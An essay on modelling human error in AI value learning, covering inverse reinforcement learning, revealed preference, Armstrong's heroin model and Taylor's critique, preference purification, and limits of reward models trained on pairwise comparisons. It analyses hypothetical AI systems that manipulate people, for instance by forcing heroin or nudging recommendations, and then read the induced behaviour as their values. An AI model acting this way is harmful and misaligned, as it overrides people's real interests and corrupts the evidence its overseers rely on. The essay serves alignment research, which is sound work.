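# Modelling human bias in value learning and what it means for detecting manipulation

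## Why reading values from behaviour needs a theory of error

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to build systems that infer what people want from what they do and say, so that nobody has to write human values down by hand. But people often act against what they themselves consider good, sometimes out of habit or weakness and sometimes because someone has manipulated them. An AI that learns from behaviour therefore needs an account of how people's behaviour differs from their values. If the AI can influence the people it learns from, the account must also cover that influence.

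A man who has smoked for thirty years buys another packet of cigarettes. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and, by his own standards, better off without it. Under both explanations he buys the packet today and will probably buy another tomorrow. Even offering him a treatment that reliably ended the craving might not settle the matter. An addict who dislikes smoking ought to accept it, but he might refuse because he is in denial about his health or feels sure he would relapse. The hypothesis that he values smoking would then keep predicting his behaviour well. The difference still matters, because an assistant that believes he values smoking will add cigarettes to his shopping list, while one that believes he is addicted will not bring them up. His purchases would also look the same if the assistant itself had got him started.

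### Values, errors and the rule that joins them

In this literature, a person's values are a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for that person, usually written as a function that gives each outcome a number. Economists tend to call it a utility function and machine learning researchers a reward function. Philosophers start from the simpler idea of a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry treats as a subjective comparison, such as "she prefers X to Y". The numbers are a way to record many such comparisons at once. Behaviour is whatever an observer can record, including what people say about themselves.

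In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. By that definition, the smoker who buys cigarettes prefers them. Economists have largely not adopted this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it is no use for building an AI that notices mistakes, because it leaves no room for them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gormann and Armstrong (2022) warn that an AI that treats people as rational risks mistaking their irrationalities for values.

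Random errors average out over many choices, but a bias pushes the same way each time, so more data makes it look more like a preference. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah, a researcher who has tried to learn human biases from data, gave the usual example, hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark down future goods more steeply than could plausibly be rational. Someone who prefers £15 in eleven days to £10 in ten may still take the £10 when the tenth day comes.

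Whether a pattern of behaviour counts as a bias can depend on the model an observer fits to it. Earlier studies of a simple gambling task, with two levers that each pay out at some unknown rate, had concluded that people learn more from good news and from news that confirms their choice. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted the standard learning model to the behaviour of an agent that has neither bias and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The fitted model still showed both biases. A Bayesian learner weighs good and bad news equally but changes its beliefs less as evidence accumulates, and fitting the standard model made this decline look like the two biases.

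What joins values to behaviour, errors included, is a theory of expression. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it as μ in his *Heroin model* (2016), a short post about an AI that assumes a rational human and ends up forcing heroin on him. The theory takes two inputs, a utility function U that the person might have and an action a that the AI might take. It returns a probability for each response h that the person could make, written μ(h | U, a). Given μ and some starting beliefs about U, an AI can turn responses into conclusions about values by Bayes' rule:

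P(U | h, a) = μ(h | U, a) × P(U) / Σ μ(h | U′, a) × P(U′)

where the sum runs over every utility function U′ that the AI considers possible. In words: take how likely you thought these values were before, multiply by how likely the response would be if they were the person's values, and rescale so that everything adds to one. The formula as it stands also assumes that P(U) does not depend on a, so that values are a fact to discover and nothing the AI does can change them.

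An example with invented numbers shows how much the AI's conclusion about the smoker depends on μ. Suppose the AI starts at even odds on whether he values smoking, and its theory gives a purchase probability of 0.9 if he does and 0.1 if he does not. One purchase raises the AI's confidence that he values smoking to 90%. If the theory instead allows for addiction, so that a man who does not value smoking still buys with probability 0.8, the same purchase raises it only to 53%. If addiction makes the two probabilities equal, the AI stays at 50% however many packets he buys.

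Small mistakes in μ compound as the data set grows. If both probabilities are really 0.9 but the AI's theory puts them at 0.9 and 0.8, then twenty purchases, treated as independent, will make the AI about 91% confident in a conclusion for which it has no evidence.

### Rewards, robots and planners

Most of the technical work is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the machine looks for behaviour that earns it. IRL instead infers the reward from behaviour. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), the data are a log of situations and an expert's decisions, and the task is to recover the reward, which the log doesn't include. An engineer might want to recover the reward behind expert driving, or a labour economist the utility function behind workers' choices among job offers.

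In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot observes a human while both act in a shared environment and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter, θ, which only the human sees, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. She has a reason to act instructively, because she gains when the robot infers θ correctly. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that this set-up falsely assumes that people know their own values and pursue them either rationally or with one particular kind of noise.

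To drop the second assumption, researchers model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, including any errors. The pair explains the person's policy π (what they would do in each situation) when p(R) = π. For the smoker, a rational planner and a liking for cigarettes produce the same policy as an addicted planner and a dislike of them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (Shah et al., 2019) states the general point that either a term in the reward or a bias in the planner can explain any particular behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that observing behaviour is not enough to identify the right pair, even with a preference for simple explanations.

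A planner and a theory of expression, μ, are nearly the same object, but μ importantly takes the AI's action as a separate input. Without that input, a model of the person cannot represent the fact that somebody handed him the cigarettes.

### What the noisy-rational rule can and cannot excuse

The usual theory of expression in applied work is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann rule. It has served well in many reward-inference applications, and it does allow people to err. The probability of choosing option a is

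P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

where Q(a) is the value of the option to the person, later consequences included, the sum runs over all the options a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 they choose blindly, and as β grows they approach perfection.

Suppose that going without is worth one unit more to the smoker than buying. With β = 1, he buys with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. With β = 3, he buys about 5% of the time. The rule therefore allows lapses, but never a lapse that is more common than the right choice. Whenever β is above zero, the better option has the higher probability at every choice, and errors are rarer the more value they lose. Under this rule, errors are random scatter around the person's values, with no systematic bias.

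The same rule can be used in reverse, to infer his preferences from his choices. If he buys on 95 days out of 100, the rule can fit this only by giving buying a higher value than not buying. The gap is ln(0.95/0.05)/β, or 2.9 units at β = 1. Assuming more noise makes the gap larger. At β = 0.5 it doubles to 5.9 units, because a noisier chooser would need a stronger preference to be that consistent. Under this rule, an addiction therefore looks like an intense preference, because the behaviour it produces is consistent.

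Even the scatter need not be error. Kang proves that two different models lead to this same rule. Econometricians suppose that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a private shock that changes with every choice and that the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers suppose that the person's objective includes a bonus for spreading choices around. If the shocks follow a standard distribution and the bonus has a matching size, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so no log of behaviour can show which is right. In the econometricians' model, the man who buys on 27 days out of 100 has made no mistakes, because he wanted a cigarette on those days.

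### The error model as the main affair

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, recognised early how important a theory of error is. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he considered an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought that finding any reasonable approximation to what that person wants would still be a wide open problem.

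He argued that the kind of model needed depends on the aim of value learning. If the aim is to match an expert, an accurate model of the expert is enough, and a crude model of error will do for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another. If the aim is to do better than the expert, for instance at designing a city, accuracy is not enough, because a perfect copy of the expert includes the expert's faults. An error model, which he called "the main affair", is needed to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Improving a model's predictions, the usual way to make it better, does not help with this. He guessed that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

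Christiano's argument applies when an AI is meant to surpass the people it learns from. Manipulation creates the need for a theory of error sooner, because even an AI of ordinary ability produces part of its own evidence when it acts on people and then learns from their reactions. It has to distinguish that part from the rest. This may not require a full catalogue of human error, only a list of the AI's possible actions that would make the evidence unreliable, though that list would still be long.

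### Three kinds of theory

Theories of expression fall roughly into three kinds. Under a no-bias theory, every response correctly reflects the person's values, with at most some random noise. An over-biased theory attributes so much to error, or places so few limits on it, that behaviour hardly constrains the values. An intermediate theory specifies particular errors and the conditions that cause them, and treats all other behaviour as evidence of the person's values.

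Most of the ideas behind this division come from Armstrong, though he did not present the three kinds of theory together. The "Q-rational" model defined in his *Model of human (ir)rationality*, also from 2016, is a no-bias theory. In it, every reward function leads to the best policy for someone with that reward and some fixed set of beliefs, Q. In the same post, an AI's action overwrites the reward if the person then behaves the same way whatever their reward was, while the AI still considers opposite rewards possible. A theory is over-biased if every action overwrites the reward, and intermediate if only some do. The rest of the post sketches specific errors, in which people revise only some of their beliefs given new information and revise those by the wrong amount, fail to think of many available actions, and behave like several agents with different aims whose influence shifts with the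 circumstances.

A later post, *Abstract model of human bias*, considers an AI that describes two options and asks a person which is better. Armstrong first assumes that the AI can get whichever answer it likes by choosing among logically equivalent descriptions, and that it can also reshape the person over time. Under these assumptions, he observes, it is meaningless to speak of the person's preferences. He then adds examples of interactions that people agree are fair, honest and informative, along with examples of bad ones, and the person's answers start to become meaningful again. He did not expect even this version to converge on anything good without further assumptions.

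A small example shows where the kinds differ. A man has never smoked. The AI either leaves him alone or gives him free cigarettes for a month, and afterwards he buys a packet. As before, the probabilities are invented and the AI starts at even odds.

| Theory | Chance he buys, AI left him alone (values smoking / does not) | Chance he buys, AI supplied him (values smoking / does not) | AI's confidence that he values smoking, after a purchase |
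|---|---|---|---|
| No-bias | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% in both cases |
| Over-biased | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 50% in both cases |
| Intermediate | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 90% if left alone, 50% if supplied |

A working definition of manipulation is influence that changes what a person does or says they want without that change being good evidence of their values. People dispute this definition, but it is enough to define "detectable" precisely. An AI can detect a manipulation when, under its theory, the person's response has nearly the same probability under opposed values after one of the AI's acts, and clearly different probabilities after another. Only the theory in the intermediate row meets this condition. With the no-bias theory, the AI treats a purchase it induced as evidence of the man's values. With the over-biased theory, it rightly learns nothing from the induced purchase,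 but it also learns nothing from one he makes freely, so it cannot tell that its month of gifts made any difference to the evidence.

None of this shows that the intermediate row is correct. Someone had to choose the second 0.9, and that judgement is not always easy. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* describes chocolates that differ in a single detail and sell for different prices as a result. The detail's influence on the price is clearly a bias in one case, clearly taste in another, and open to argument in the case between them. The AI cannot be left to fill in the row itself either. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong considers a robot that simply recognises which of its own actions are manipulative, such as tricks, drugs and effective propaganda, but he objects that a robot with this ability would not have had the problem in the first place.

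## Theories with no bias: every choice reveals a preference

For well over half a century, most economists have used a no-bias theory to judge whether people are better off. Their method, called revealed preference, infers what is good for people from what they choose. Caltech economist Kirby Nielsen sums it up as "I choose what I prefer". If a shopper takes apples when she could have had oranges, economists using this method infer that she prefers apples and don't need to ask whether her choice was a mistake.

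### The case for taking choices at face value

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) sets out three premises behind the method: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements follow coherent and stable preferences, and when we choose, we act on those preferences to benefit ourselves. Together, the premises turn a question about value into a question of fact. If a policy leads Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, an economist can then judge whether she is better off by finding out whether she would choose the salad.

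Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to Norma: it is her life, and only she has direct access to how it feels. He thinks these reasons still hold despite behavioural economists' evidence of human error, because that evidence shows people misunderstanding their options. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes more than apples, so she takes it and gets pears, which she likes less. Her preference for apples over pears was not a mistake, and Bernheim argues that economic research has never shown anyone's preferences to be mistaken when they understand the outcomes. An analyst who thinks she ought to like pears more just has a different idea of a good life.

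Bernheim would not defer to Norma's choice of the yellow box, so he does not fully hold a no-bias theory. But he also warns that departing from the theory can lead to circular reasoning. Economists often identify mistakes by looking for choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. Avoiding this circularity requires an outside judgement about what counts as a mistake, and whoever makes it may bring in their own views about how other people should live. The worry is greater with AI, because an AI that is allowed to declare choices mistaken always has an excuse to overrule people for their own good.

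Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) note that even an economist who assumes perfect rationality needs further assumptions to infer from people's choices what is good for them. They add that, with such assumptions, choices can reveal both preferences and mistakes.

An observer always has to assume what the options are. The usual test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y and rejects X when both are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays for tea with a friend rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. This breaks the axiom, but the visitor hardly seems irrational, since tea with a friend who offers cocaine is not quite the same option as tea with one who doesn't. If the observer lists the two as separate options,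 the inconsistency disappears. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that users of the method must assume something about people's mental states to decide which options they are choosing between, and argues that the method is still defensible. However, if observers can redescribe options freely enough, any behaviour counts as consistent.

### Addiction without error

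Economists have a well-known no-bias theory even of addiction, which looks like the hardest case for a theory without error. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) treat the addict as someone who follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. Past consumption strongly affects present consumption, so a small departure from a steady habit can grow into heavy use or lead to abstention. From this they derive several behaviours that people usually blame on weakness. In their model, addicts go on binges, end strong addictions by stopping abruptly, and respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

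As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain, people in this model know that the activity is addictive and may take it up anyway, because they expect the benefits to outweigh all the drawbacks. The model predicts that addicts respond today to prices they expect later. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi showed that earlier evidence for this was fragile, then devised a better test using the months between a state passing a cigarette tax rise and the rise taking effect. They found that consumption dropped once the rise was announced.

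This result shows that smokers look ahead, which is a success for a theory that many people would dismiss at once. However, it does not show that smokers endorse their habit, because a smoker who looks ahead and dislikes what he sees might also cut down when he hears of a coming tax. The difference matters for policy, because under the rational model a government should regulate cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to others.

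### The heroin model

In Becker and Murphy's theory the addict chooses to start, but in Armstrong's *Heroin model* an AI can make that choice for him. The AI can either force heroin on a man (F) or leave him alone (~F). The man then strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it out, is indifferent, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These responses have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what he wants. He will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on him and moderately avoid it otherwise, but the AI doesn't know this at the start.

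The AI considers five simple utility functions, one for each response. U(++) means that the man strongly prefers heroin, U(+) that he prefers it, U(0) that he is indifferent, U(−) that he prefers to avoid it and U(−−) that he strongly prefers to avoid it. The AI also considers conditional utilities, written as pairs that give his preference if the AI forces heroin on him, then his preference if it doesn't. Under U(++,−), for example, he strongly prefers heroin if he is injected and prefers to avoid it if he isn't. Five of the 25 pairs, such as U(++,++), repeat a simple utility, which leaves 20 new ones.

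Each utility function scores each of the AI's actions. The size of the score is the strength of the man's preference, and the sign depends on whether the action gives him what he prefers.

| Utility function | Score if the AI forces heroin | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| U(++) | 2 | −2 |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 |
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 |

The simplest theory of expression is that the man is rational. Under this theory, a man with U(++) strongly seeks heroin whatever the AI does, and a man with U(++,−) strongly seeks it after an injection and avoids it otherwise. Every probability in μ is therefore 0 or 1.

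The AI starts out ignorant but sensible. Its prior favours simple utilities, and its designers have told it vaguely that people consider heroin a bad thing, so it gives U(−) and U(−−) a probability of 0.45 each. The remaining 0.1 covers all the other utility functions. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to U(++), the utility most favourable to forcing, the expected score for forcing would be

0.1 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −1.15

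Under each of these three utilities, leaving him alone scores the exact opposite of forcing, so its expected score would be 1.15.

Some of the 0.1 belongs to less favourable utilities, so the true figure is below −1.15 for forcing and above 1.15 for not forcing, and the AI therefore leaves the man alone.

Now suppose that, before acting, the AI learns everything about how people behave, including what this man would do in each case. He would crave heroin after an injection, so only the five utility functions with ++ in first place remain. He would mildly avoid it without one, so of those five only U(++,−), which has − in second place, is left. Its prior probability was less than 0.1 and might have been tiny, but Bayes' rule raises it to 1 because no other function fits. Forcing now scores 2 and not forcing scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the man.

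Christiano had warned that better prediction would not help an AI separate errors from values, and in this model it does harm. The ignorant AI behaved well because its prior included the correct information that heroin is bad for people, which the accurate data then overrode. More data would not fix this, because any behaviour the man could show is rational under some conditional utility. Bernheim mentions that some economists handle awkward choices similarly, by redefining what people are choosing between. The conditional utilities let the AI do this automatically.

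The theory also cannot represent manipulation, because nothing the AI does can make opposed values predict the same response. Under this μ, craving after an injection has probability 1 if the man strongly wants heroin in that situation and 0 if he doesn't, so the craving that the AI caused counts as perfect evidence that he does. Armstrong points out that the AI believes it is discovering a fixed fact about the man, which it could not change if it tried. Someone who believes that heroin overwrites a person's preferences would describe the same AI as changing the man to make him easier to satisfy.

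### A report made at gunpoint

Armstrong (2016) gave a shorter example in the discussion under a second post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. Someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are maximally happy. On any sensible model, a person who then reports this is lying. Armstrong wrote that an AI that assumes people are rational will conclude that the person really likes being threatened in this way.

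This example is weaker than the heroin model because lying to a gunman is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret what people say about their preferences. An observer can treat the answer as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, which makes false answers hard to explain. Or the observer can treat it as another piece of behaviour, which may be influenced by other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status. On the second reading, a no-bias theory handles the gunman example well, because the person prefers lying to being shot and the AI learns nothing about how happy they are. The theory fails only if the AI takes the answer at face value, as systems trained on people's ratings tend to do.

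The heroin model does not depend on trusting what anyone says. The addict sincerely wants heroin and will go to some trouble to get it.

### Whether the forced branch is really better

The man may not even be making a mistake. If a drug's only effect were to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms, it would make sense to refuse the first dose but, after somebody had forced it on you, to want the second. A conditional utility describes such a person correctly, yet injecting him would plainly be wrong. On this view, the AI's error is in how it compares a life with the drug to a life without it.

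Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher whose conversation with Armstrong had prompted the model, objected to this comparison in the discussion of the *Heroin model*. The man never gets to decide whether the AI forces heroin on him. His behaviour shows what he wants after an injection and what he wants without one, but not which situation he would rather be in. A conditional utility of "U1 if the AI forces heroin, U2 otherwise" therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour as "U1 − 1000 if the AI forces heroin, U2 otherwise". With Armstrong's numbers, forcing heroin scores 2 under the first and −998 under the second, while leaving the man alone scores 1 under both. Subtracting anything more than 1 would reverse the AI's decision. Which version the AI learns depends on its prior, so Taylor called the resulting behaviour undefined.

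She was right that the 2 and the 1 do not come from the man's behaviour. They come from a scoring convention in which satisfying a stronger desire improves a life more. Revealed preference theory has the same gap even on its own terms because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, and their choices do not reveal those preferences.

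Taylor proposed filling the gap by observing more of the man's behaviour. Suppose that giving heroin always brings about some other event X, and that the man can influence whether X happens. If he is rational, he will try to bring X about if he is better off with it, and try to prevent it if his true utility is the one with 1000 subtracted. If he does neither, the AI should conclude that the two branches are about equally good for him, which leaves it no incentive to cause X. By this rule, if the man bolts his door when he sees the AI coming with a syringe, he has shown that he ranks the forced branch lower, and the AI should leave him alone.

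The proposal fits well with Becker and Murphy's theory. In their theory, a person knows the consequences before he starts taking a drug, so his decision to start shows that he prefers a life with the drug to a life without it. An AI that forces the drug on him removes that decision, so it can no longer be used to infer which life he prefers.

Armstrong accepted part of the criticism. He answered that comparing any two utility functions requires a common scale, and that a method for finding one might also work between the branches of a single conditional utility. He explained that he had originally framed the model in terms of reward signals, with the AI estimating the size of a reward from what the man did afterwards. If the man desperately sought heroin, that counted as evidence that heroin gave him a large reward. Taylor asked why it was not equally good evidence that his life without heroin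 was terrible, and Armstrong conceded the point.

They also disagreed about whether the AI makes the man easier to satisfy. Armstrong thought so, since a single desire for heroin would replace difficult preferences about things like art and meaning. Taylor replied that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could provide. An AI that aimed for easily satisfied preferences would make people want something already true, such as for light to travel faster than 100 metres per second.

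Armstrong saw heroin as a first step towards that. Once the man is addicted, the AI can pick any reward function r, ask him whether r is his true one, and offer him heroin if he says yes. A rational man would presumably not misstate his lifelong goals for one dose, so an AI that assumes he is rational has to believe him. Taylor expected that a precise version of this argument would also fail, again because r and r − 1000 produce the same behaviour. Neither of them worked out a precise version in the exchange.

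Taylor's objection refutes the claim that the man's behaviour alone leads the AI to inject him, but it does not make the AI safe. The AI is no longer 90% confident that heroin is bad, and its decision now depends on a number that it cannot learn by watching the man in either situation. If its prior happens to contain the right number, the AI will leave him alone. But if someone else injects him, the AI will still treat his craving as what he wants and keep supplying him with heroin.

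Her rule for setting the number helps against open force, which the victim can see coming and resist. It helps much less against influence that people don't notice. They don't resist a slow change in what an assistant recommends, for example, and under the rule their inaction counts as indifference. The AI then has no reason to cause or avoid the change, so any small side benefit could determine whether it does. An AI might also talk the man into opening the door. Under a theory that assumes people make no errors, this would be good evidence that he wants the injection.

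### Adding noise

A fair test of the no-bias position should also allow for random slips. Taylor gave such an example in the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the man likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to him if he likes it and −5 if he doesn't, and going without is worth 0. Whether or not the AI gives him heroin, it expects him to state his true preference with probability 0.8. Giving him heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI would learn just as much by asking him without giving him any, so it doesn't give him heroin.

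The AI abstains from giving him heroin because it does not know what the drug does to people, not because of the noise. As Taylor acknowledged, it wrongly predicts that he would probably still say he disliked heroin after being given it, with a 56% chance by her numbers. If someone gave him the drug and he then said he liked it, the AI would become 73% confident that he does, and the expected value of another dose would rise to about 2.3.

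Armstrong replied that his AI can predict the effect of heroin in advance and explain it as a conditional preference. For instance, the man might like heroin given some minor fact that is true only if the AI forces the drug on him. Taylor and Christiano objected that this seems to need one model to predict behaviour and a separate one to interpret it, an odd design that they had not seen anyone propose. Christiano also argued that an AI that treats values as fixed before it acts has no incentive to influence what people say.

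If the AI's prior does include conditional utilities, the Boltzmann rule only slows the AI's inference. Suppose the man has just two possible responses and, to use invented numbers, he seeks heroin on 95 of every 100 days with an injection and avoids it on 73 of every 100 days without one. At β = 1, the rule converts these frequencies into a preference of 2.9 units for heroin after an injection and 1 unit against it otherwise. This is U(++,−) with slightly different numbers.

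The AI may at first consider a simple mild dislike 100 times more likely than this conditional utility. But a man with a simple mild dislike would seek heroin after an injection on only 27 days out of 100, so each day he seeks it multiplies the odds of the conditional utility by 0.95/0.27, or about 3.5. After four such days in a row, the AI considers the conditional utility more likely.

Changing β does not help, because it rescales both preferences equally. The man's craving stops counting as evidence that he wants heroin only at β = 0, where his refusal before the injection also stops counting. Noise does not answer Taylor's objection either. Subtracting 1000 from the value of every option in the forced branch multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, which cancels, so the man's choices still carry no information about which branch is better for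 him.

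## Theories with too much bias: behaviour says little about values

Modelling human error as random noise does not stop an AI from mistaking a craving for a preference, so its designers might give it a theory in which people make many systematic errors. Behavioural economists have found many such errors. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and chose whether to sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second.

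Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that receiving the mug first is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, but that this does not tell us which price is the mistake. They describe another study in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even though the delivery time was the same. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein were struck by how much the details of enrolling in a pension scheme, such as the default option, affect what people save for retirement.

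Choices can also create lasting preferences. *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences* (Ariely and Norton, 2008) describes an experiment in which people said whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then bid for it in an auction. People with higher numbers bid more. Their later bids were consistent with the first, higher for better bottles and lower for worse ones. Ariely and Norton call this self-herding, in which people infer from their past actions that they must have valued something, and act accordingly. An observer of the later bids would see orderly preferences that were based on a random number.

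Some of the evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. In a common type of study, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* notes that Chen and Risen found a serious methodological problem in this research in 2010. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may have liked the chosen item slightly more from the start, and the second rating may reflect that. The wine experiment avoids this problem because social security numbers have nothing to do with taste in wine.

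*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies Ariely and Norton's argument to systems that choose what to show people. If such a system gets better at predicting a user, it may have learned what she likes, she may have changed, or it may have taught her to behave in ways that suit its objective.

If choices depend this much on circumstances, a planner cannot help people just by giving them what they choose. Sunstein and Thaler's example is a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. She has to display something prominently, and she can't defer to her customers' preferences because they have no settled ones before she lays out the food. They conclude that she should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person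 would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An AI assistant is in the same position as the director whenever it decides how to word an answer.

### The inner rational agent

Critics and some defenders of this method call it preference purification. It assumes that removing a person's errors would leave consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce consistent preferences.

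They test the idea on Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. Suppose Joe acquires Einstein's intelligence, a memory containing all published information, and Gandhi's self-control, while his tastes stay the same. He now knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by still taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes might therefore reveal no preference between cake and fruit.

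The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He argued that if Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then these things matter more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in a mirror and is not hungry. In the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self does not settle the matter, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

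*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality means reaching one's attitudes by good reasoning, while structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences are just those a person would have if their attitudes fitted together, they do not require a hidden reasoner. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology, but an observer still faces the original difficulty, because a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

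The critics accept that people make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and Infante and colleagues call this a mistake because customers can be assumed to want to pay less. They also accept that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a far-sighted part and an impulsive part. A smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit may therefore be an easier case than Joe.

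For the harder cases, they suggest that economists should describe their work as regularisation, which means tidying inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. They also mention the option of respecting people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. This is less attractive when whoever must respect the choices also arranges the options, as an AI often would.

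### When responses carry no information

A designer might conclude from this that people's responses are no evidence of their values. Then μ(h | U, a) would be the same for every utility function U, so no response would change the AI's beliefs about their values.

Armstrong's correction to the *Heroin model* applies this idea only to the man's craving after an injection, whereas the over-biased theory applies it to everything he does.

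With Armstrong's original prior, on which heroin is probably bad for the man, the AI would never inject him. But this relies entirely on its designers having been right. Suppose they were wrong, and the AI gives a probability of 0.45 each to U(++) and U(+), the two utilities on which he likes heroin, and only 0.1 to U(−−), on which he strongly dislikes it. Armstrong does not consider this case, and the numbers are an invented mirror image of his. The expected score for forcing heroin on the man is now

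0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.9 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 1.15

and the score for leaving him alone is −1.15, so the AI injects him. He may in fact hate heroin. He can refuse it, bolt the door and beg the AI to stop, and the score for forcing will still be 1.15.

Giving his protests even a little weight would eventually stop the AI from forcing heroin on him. If the AI considered each protest 1.2 times as likely from a man who hates heroin as from a man who likes it, the score for forcing would fall below zero after eleven independent protests. An AI that assumed he was rational would need only one clear sign of strong avoidance, because no rational man with U(++) or U(+) would give it. The no-bias theory is therefore the safer of the two here, even though it did so badly in the original heroin model.

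The over-biased AI also has no reason to ask the man what he wants, because no answer could change its decision.

### When errors can take any shape

An AI that fits both values and errors to the data could predict behaviour accurately. However, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, for one common kind of data, fitting both reveals nothing about values unless something restricts the errors.

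The data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options, for example two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which then guides the language model's training. The standard method, called Bradley–Terry, is the noisy-rational rule applied to two options. It assumes that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log odds of choosing the first, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing the other. If raters split evenly, this rule implies that the two answers are equally good. Xing objects that one answer might be much better in a way that raters did not notice. For example, a rater with limited time may notice that an answer is fluent but not that it is subtly misleading.

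To allow for this, Xing writes the log odds ℓ of choosing the first answer as

ℓ = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better a person would judge the first answer to be after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the person gives to that difference. The default η covers influences that do not depend on the difference, such as the answers' order or format. All three can vary from pair to pair. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of looking more closely.

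Suppose raters choose a fluent answer A over a dry answer B 73% of the time, which gives log odds of about 1. The values below are invented, and every row fits the votes equally well.

| Explanation | Δ (A's value minus B's) | Attention β | Default η | Log odds η + β × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B are equally good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B is better, but fluency wins votes | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
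| B is far better, but raters barely notice | −10 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

A million more votes would make the 73% estimate more precise, but wouldn't favour any row. Xing's proposition generalises this. For any rewards and any attention levels, setting η = ℓ − β × Δ for each pair makes the model fit the data perfectly. A prior could favour one row over another, but then the conclusion would come from the prior, much as it did in the heroin example. Mindermann and Armstrong proved a related result about behaviour in general.

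If we rule out defaults by setting every η to zero, the answer that most raters choose must be the better one, but the size of the difference remains unknown. A could be better by 1 with β at 1, or by 100 with β at 0.01.

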